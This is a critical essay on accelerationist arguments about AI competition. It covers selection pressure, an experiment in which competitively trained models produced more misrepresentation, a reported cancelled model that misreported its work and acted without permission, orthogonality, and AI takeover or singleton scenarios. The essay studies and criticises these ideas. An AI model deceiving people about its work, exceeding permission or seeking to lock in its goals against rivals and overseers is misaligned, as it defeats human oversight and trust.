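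One objection to Hendrycks's argument comes from his own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser. Chrome beat Internet Explorer largely by being faster and more secure. Another objection is that developers choose what to copy, much as dog breeders do, and breeders turned wolves into animals that like people. Hendrycks anticipates this second objection and replies that people can select only for what they can see, so training that rewards answers for looking true will also reward convincing falsehoods.

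Another objection is that a few companies build the leading systems and can retrain an entire line of models between versions. Their deliberate changes may then matter more than natural selection, provided they can reliably control their models' goals.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter systems that happen to be harder to understand. With a definition that broad, a world full of selfish AIs could be anything from a disaster to a mild inconvenience.

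El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested part of the argument. They had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A larger model simulated an audience of 20 people and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the small models on the winning messages and, in one version of the experiment, also on the audience's comments. The table gives the results for that version. In the table, harm means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

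| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Human volunteers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56 percent of the time, so the gains were not limited to the simulated audience.

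The results fit Hendrycks's prediction only loosely. Most of the messages stayed clean, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won hardly any more customers. The simulated shoppers also could not return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, or warn their friends about the seller. El and Zou showed the effects of competition for attention when nobody punishes lying, and Boeree would expect competition to be unhealthy under those conditions.

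### AI developers in 2026

Boeree argued in 2023 that each new company in the race to build general AI would push the others to spend more on progress and less on safety. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, a decision that Boeree's account makes seem unlikely. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was less honest about what it had and had not done, and pressed ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

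Accelerationists can fairly point out that OpenAI made this decision after its own tests, and that an agent that misreports its work is a bad product. Commercial interest and safety therefore favored the same decision. Hendrycks's readers can point out that the more capable model was also the more deceptive one, and that Zeff calls such a cancellation rare. The case does not show what OpenAI would have done about a flaw that customers could not see, or one that made the model more profitable.

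The heads of the leading AI companies do not seem to think competition will be enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both joined a call for slower development in September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that AI labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

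To measure such limits, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. He admits that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

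Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It takes no account of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that reached the limit could put its extra effort there, and its models would keep improving while its score stayed the same. Alexander would recognize the pattern, in which competitors who agree to restrain themselves in one respect start competing in another.

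Some of the conditions that Boeree lists are beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. That would provide information and some oversight, but it would not penalize a lab that breaks its commitments or bind labs that made none. An accelerationist might add that companies leading a race have an interest in rules that keep the others behind them.

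Still, these proposals are unlike the planning that the *Notes* attack. The labs would decide what to build and how to build it, just as refiners decided how to make gasoline under the limit on lead. The proposals would be harder to put into practice because the labs do not yet agree on how to measure what a model can do, whereas chemists can measure the lead in gasoline.

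## Whether the winners would be worth having

The cases so far mostly concern competitors who needed people as customers, workers or voters. The fourth premise, that what wins will be worth having, must also hold when the winners are machines that don't need people. Whether it holds depends on what very intelligent minds would want and whether they would experience anything.

### Can a brilliant mind have a stupid goal?

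The orthogonality thesis, which Alexander thinks Land overlooked, is about final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. In the weak form, a brilliant mind that wants only paper clips is possible. Yudkowsky also describes a strong form, in which designing such a mind involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

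The case for the weak form is that a planner needs both a way to predict the results of its actions and a way to rank those results, and better predictions do not by themselves change the ranking. An AI could therefore understand human morality perfectly and still put paper clips first, just as a con artist can understand a victim's feelings without caring about them.

Land's reply starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's observation that an AI will usually try to survive, gather resources and become more capable, whatever its final goal, because these help with almost any goal. AI-risk writers treat such drives as means, and as a reason for alarm, since the paper-clip maker has them too. Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter. In his view, every final goal found in nature is an exaggerated instrumental one. Animals, for example, enjoy food and sex because ancestors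 who pursued them left more descendants. Intelligence improves all other means, so he expects an AI devoted to its own intelligence to beat an AI with any other goal.

Land also thinks people should want this. Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the murders and his present values condemn them, and an AI would have the same reason to protect its goals. Land's version of the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land would take it, and he considers refusal self-defeating because anyone who argues for refusing relies on the thinking they decline to trust.

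But people can rely on reasoning without valuing it above everything else. A mother might think hard about the pill and decide not to risk losing her love for her children.

### A narrow goal as a handicap

The fullest recent defense of Land's view is lumpenspace's *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous blogger, grants that a paper-clip maker is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but he doubts that a goal like making paper clips would survive training, self-modification and competition.

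Lumpenspace's main argument is that keeping a fixed goal puts the paper-clip maker at a disadvantage. To win, it has to learn physics, economics and strategy. As its picture of the world changes, it has to keep translating "paper clip", a rough human category, into its new concepts. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals without this burden. Lumpenspace calls the burden an "alignment tax" and expects the eventual winners to pursue "intelligence optimization itself".

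Even a tiny tax could matter. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and the tax makes the paper-clip maker's growth factor 0.1 percent lower than its rival's in each round. After 1,000 rounds it has 37 percent of its rival's resources, and after 5,000 rounds it has less than 1 percent.

However, the paper-clip maker can postpone most of the disadvantage its goal creates. Until it has beaten its rivals, it can do exactly what the intelligence-seeker does, and the only extra work is keeping track of its final goal. Lumpenspace accepts that an AI could do science "for now" without valuing science, but he doubts that this would survive repeated reflection and self-modification.

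He uses human beings as evidence. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, but they went on to invent birth control, build monasteries and sometimes ruin their lives by obsessing over chess. They also built the Large Hadron Collider, which has no obvious connection to the drive for food. This is good evidence that goals can change as minds become more capable, but weaker evidence that they change in Land's direction, because the monks gave up having children and most people do not devote their lives to becoming more intelligent.

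Lumpenspace also finds it odd that an AI could conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. Critics replied that it would notice and not care, just as people know that evolution gave them their love for their children and still love them.

Lumpenspace's argument also creates a problem for more optimistic accelerationists such as Andreessen, who believes the machine will keep working for human beings. "Human welfare" is at least as hard to translate into the language of physics as "paper clip". If competition eliminates every AI with a goal that hard to translate, it also eliminates the ones that care about people.

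To his credit, lumpenspace lists results that would change his mind:

- More capable models perfectly preserve their training goals as their concepts change.
- AIs that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited.
- AIs that seek intelligence routinely lose to AIs with narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- A single AI locks in a narrow goal before competition can act on it.

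The first of these requires too much of Land's opponents, since a goal could change a little and still have nothing to do with intelligence. Evidence that goals drift would not be enough to support his view either, because an AI's goal could drift from making paper clips to making staples. The contest between intelligence-seekers and narrow AIs is a better test, provided the narrow AIs start out equally capable and are free to invest in improving themselves.

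### Ants, empires and likely winners

Several readers objected that lumpenspace was attacking a claim nobody makes. They said the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that competition obviously favors some goals over others. Lumpenspace answered that many people read the thesis more broadly. He quoted an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author had polled 16 people, 14 of whom said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. That poll is far too small to show how common the reading is. Both sides have a point, because the thesis cannot show that a paper-clip maker is likely, and one could be possible even if a theory about likely winners counts against it.

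Another reader doubted that the most intelligent agents would win. The reader argued that ants thrive because they suit their surroundings, even though they evolve slowly, and that small programs that copied themselves with almost no resources and took useful parts from one another might overwhelm a few very intelligent agents. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Humanity's record against simple replicators is mixed. Vaccination eliminated smallpox, but mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, which helped defeat a worldwide campaign against malaria.

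Lumpenspace takes the possibility of a singleton more seriously. An AI with a narrow goal only has to win once, because it can then stop rivals from appearing. In the earlier example, a paper-clip maker that began with ten times its rival's resources would stay ahead for about 2,300 rounds, which might be long enough to shut the rival down. He answers that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its copies and prepare for threats it cannot foresee. He points out that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds and still declined.

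Empires, though, had neighbors, and their rulers died and left power to people with other ideas. An AI could instead make exact copies of itself and check them for errors. Guarding a monopoly would take intelligence, but the AI could value that intelligence only as a way to protect its paper clips.

### More intelligence for what?

Lumpenspace writes that a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive", and he told one commenter that he was not predicting peaceful coexistence. His defense of the fourth premise therefore supports only the version in which the winners are valuable in themselves.

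He agrees that human values are fragile, in that small changes could destroy what people now care about, but he thinks richer understanding, agency and beauty could appear in minds quite unlike human ones. That is plausible, and it would be parochial to assume that only a human brain could produce anything good. But it does not follow that a drive for intelligence would produce beauty, or that the resulting minds would treat one another decently.

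In a debate published as *ai superseding humanity is a good*, lumpenspace told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he did not know what morality a new intelligence would have, only that it "will not have boring goals". But boredom is a particular feature of human and animal minds. Yudkowsky uses it as an example of a fragile value, because a mind with every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever.

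The goal of ever more intelligence may also be emptier than it sounds. Lumpenspace ends his essay by doubting that a superintelligence would use the stars to make paper clips "when they could buy higher capacity for spending stars". But a mind that only ever used its capacity to gain more would never use it for anything else. Defenders can answer that understanding is worth having for its own sake, as many scientists believe. On that view, though, success in competition adds nothing to the value of understanding.

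### Would anybody be there?

Much of this would matter less if the winners had no experiences. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Competing minds might hand over one task after another to specialized programs until no conscious mind remained.

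*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives two answers to the worry that the winners might not be conscious. It says that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a threshold, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones. These answers fit together poorly, because if consciousness always comes with high intelligence, there would be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious ones to compete with.

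The competitive argument depends on what consciousness does. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. Selection can act only on behavior and the resources it requires, so it could not favor a being for its consciousness alone. If consciousness does improve behavior, perhaps by bringing information from different parts of the mind together, selection would favor it until something else did the same job with fewer resources. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to objects they say they cannot see, though less well than people with normal sight. This suggests that conscious vision helps human beings, but it does not show that a machine would need it.

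Scientists also disagree about which machines could be conscious. Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with a way of sharing information across a system, which software might achieve. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and its leading supporters conclude that conventional digital computers have almost none, whatever programs they run. If they are right, a civilization of such computers could outcompete every conscious rival while having almost no consciousness itself, like Bostrom's empty park. Neither theory includes a thermodynamic preference for consciousness.

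Consciousness would not be enough to make the winners' lives good. Pain is a conscious experience, and it spread because it keeps animals from injuring themselves.

### From what wins to what people should help

David Hume observed that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The fifth premise, that people should speed the process up, needs such an explanation. Even a perfect forecast of the winner would not be a reason to help it, just as correctly predicting that a party will win an election is not a reason to support that party.

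The reader who answered the *Notes* with the story of the doctor and the cancer patient was making this objection. One defender replied that e/acc treats the growth of life as good, so it does not require people to accept whatever happens and it opposes a disease that would wipe out humanity. This reply avoids the doctor's conclusion, but only by adding a value judgment that does not follow from physics. It also gives the doctor a strange reason to treat the woman, one that would no longer apply if her death did not affect civilization's growth.

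In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that accelerationists tend to conflate: that strength will lead to good things, and that strength is good wherever it leads. He suggests asking what follows if the Nazis turn out to be strong. Someone who holds only the first claim can say that strength would then be bad. His impression is that casual admirers of Land usually answer that the Nazis won't be strong, which avoids the question. He adds that anyone who only wants to back the eventual winner should back empty space, since physics seems to lead there. Carlsmith himself thinks that strength favors goodness in some ways, but he keeps the two claims separate.

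Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on these points in a three-hour debate, MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). They discussed the difference between growth and value, and between "is" and "ought", while Verdon stressed adaptability and the dangers of central control. According to a viewer's notes, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximizing free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether its supporters should then want to collapse the false vacuum. In this hypothetical collapse, space drops to a lower energy state and the change destroys everything it reaches.

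The viewer called the question bad faith and complained that Leahy kept probing Verdon's intuitions without stating his own view of AI risk. The question is certainly unfair as a description of what Verdon wants, but it is a reasonable test of whether his stated principle explains what he wants. Verdon could answer that free energy is useful only if somebody is there to use it, but then the value would lie in the users and their lives. The commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reported that Verdon cares about the amount of consciousness in the world, which is also a standard other than growth.

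Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes on the same debate, accused Verdon of switching between a mild position and a bold one. By his account, the mild Verdon accepts many ordinary points about risk and briefly admits that he values more than growth and free energy. The bold Verdon makes sweeping claims about growth and competition, then retreats when challenged. Mowshowitz says he could happily work with the mild version, and describes a third, abusive version that appears on Twitter. Mowshowitz is a critic, and people do speak loosely in long debates. But the difference between the mild and bold positions affects policy, because someone who values growth for its usual benefits can accept limits on a technology that threatens those benefits.

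Shapira debated Verdon, bayeslord and other e/acc figures in September 2023 and released the recording in December 2025 as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*. He says his opponents believe AI is unlikely to ruin the future because that would be "an illegal exception to the rule" that speeding up technology always has the highest expected value. This is an opponent's summary, but it resembles Andreessen's argument from past progress. Shapira ends the recording with a segment on why he is himself "e/acc at heart". The problem with the rule is that past technologies left people in charge of what happened next, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that might not.

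Expected value also depends on numbers that no general rule can provide. One critic of the *Notes* suggested that even a thousand years of discussion would be worthwhile if it avoided a mistake that lasts forever. A defender replied that some other disaster might destroy civilization first. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, the risk over a thousand years is 63 percent, so the defender's objection holds for a delay that long. A ten-year delay carries a risk of about 1 percent, and would be worth it for the long-term future if it reduced the danger from AI by more than that. People alive today have more to lose from waiting, because about 60 million of them die each year and AI might save some of them.

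### Judges that selection made

Accelerationists have a better reply to the charge that they confuse "is" with "ought". They argue that selection produced the values people use to judge it. Compassion, curiosity and the love of beauty all came out of the process that critics want to restrain, and Land denies that any part of a human being stands outside it. Accelerationists therefore ask why anyone should trust these values but distrust the process that produced them.

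One answer is that the origin of a value does not settle whether to keep it. Evolution also gave people cruelty and a taste for revenge, which they restrain with other evolved values. Selection produced both the critics' wish to restrain selection and Land's admiration for intelligence, so their shared origin gives no reason to trust one over the other.

The reply can also be a prediction that a process which produced good values once will do so again. This is more persuasive, but people are judging their own values by their own standards, and almost any species able to reflect would approve of its own values. The conditions that produced human values may also have been unusual. Carlsmith mentions the hypothesis that human morality owes much to early communities killing their power-hungry bullies. People evolved as rough equals who could gang up on a tyrant and needed one another's help to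 survive. AIs that trade with one another might develop honesty for similar reasons, but they would have less reason to be honest with people who could neither help nor threaten them.

### The Gardener's power

None of this makes Alexander's remedy safe. Carlsmith sees it as a bid for total control. Alexander warns that perfect coordination brings the risk of a Stalin, and he calls the choice between central authority and multipolar traps a hard problem. He still ends by wanting a Gardener over the entire universe.

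Carlsmith traces this to a deep mistrust of nature and of intelligence without the right values. People who trust neither will want someone with good values to take charge of everything. They then object only to the paper-clip maker's goal, because they would want an AI with the right goal to take over just as completely. In Yudkowsky's example of a rescue, someone uses AI to destroy the specialized chips that others would need to build a dangerous one. He says he does not actually advocate this, but the example has the same difficulty, because anyone able to destroy those chips could do a great deal else.

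Societies have learned to distrust people who seek such power, even for good causes, and have built checks and balances, individual rights and open debate partly for that reason. Carlsmith still supports some limits on competition. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement and that governments may regulate nuclear weapons, and would apply the same reasoning to AI where it fits. Such rules can forbid a particular danger without giving anyone control of the universe.
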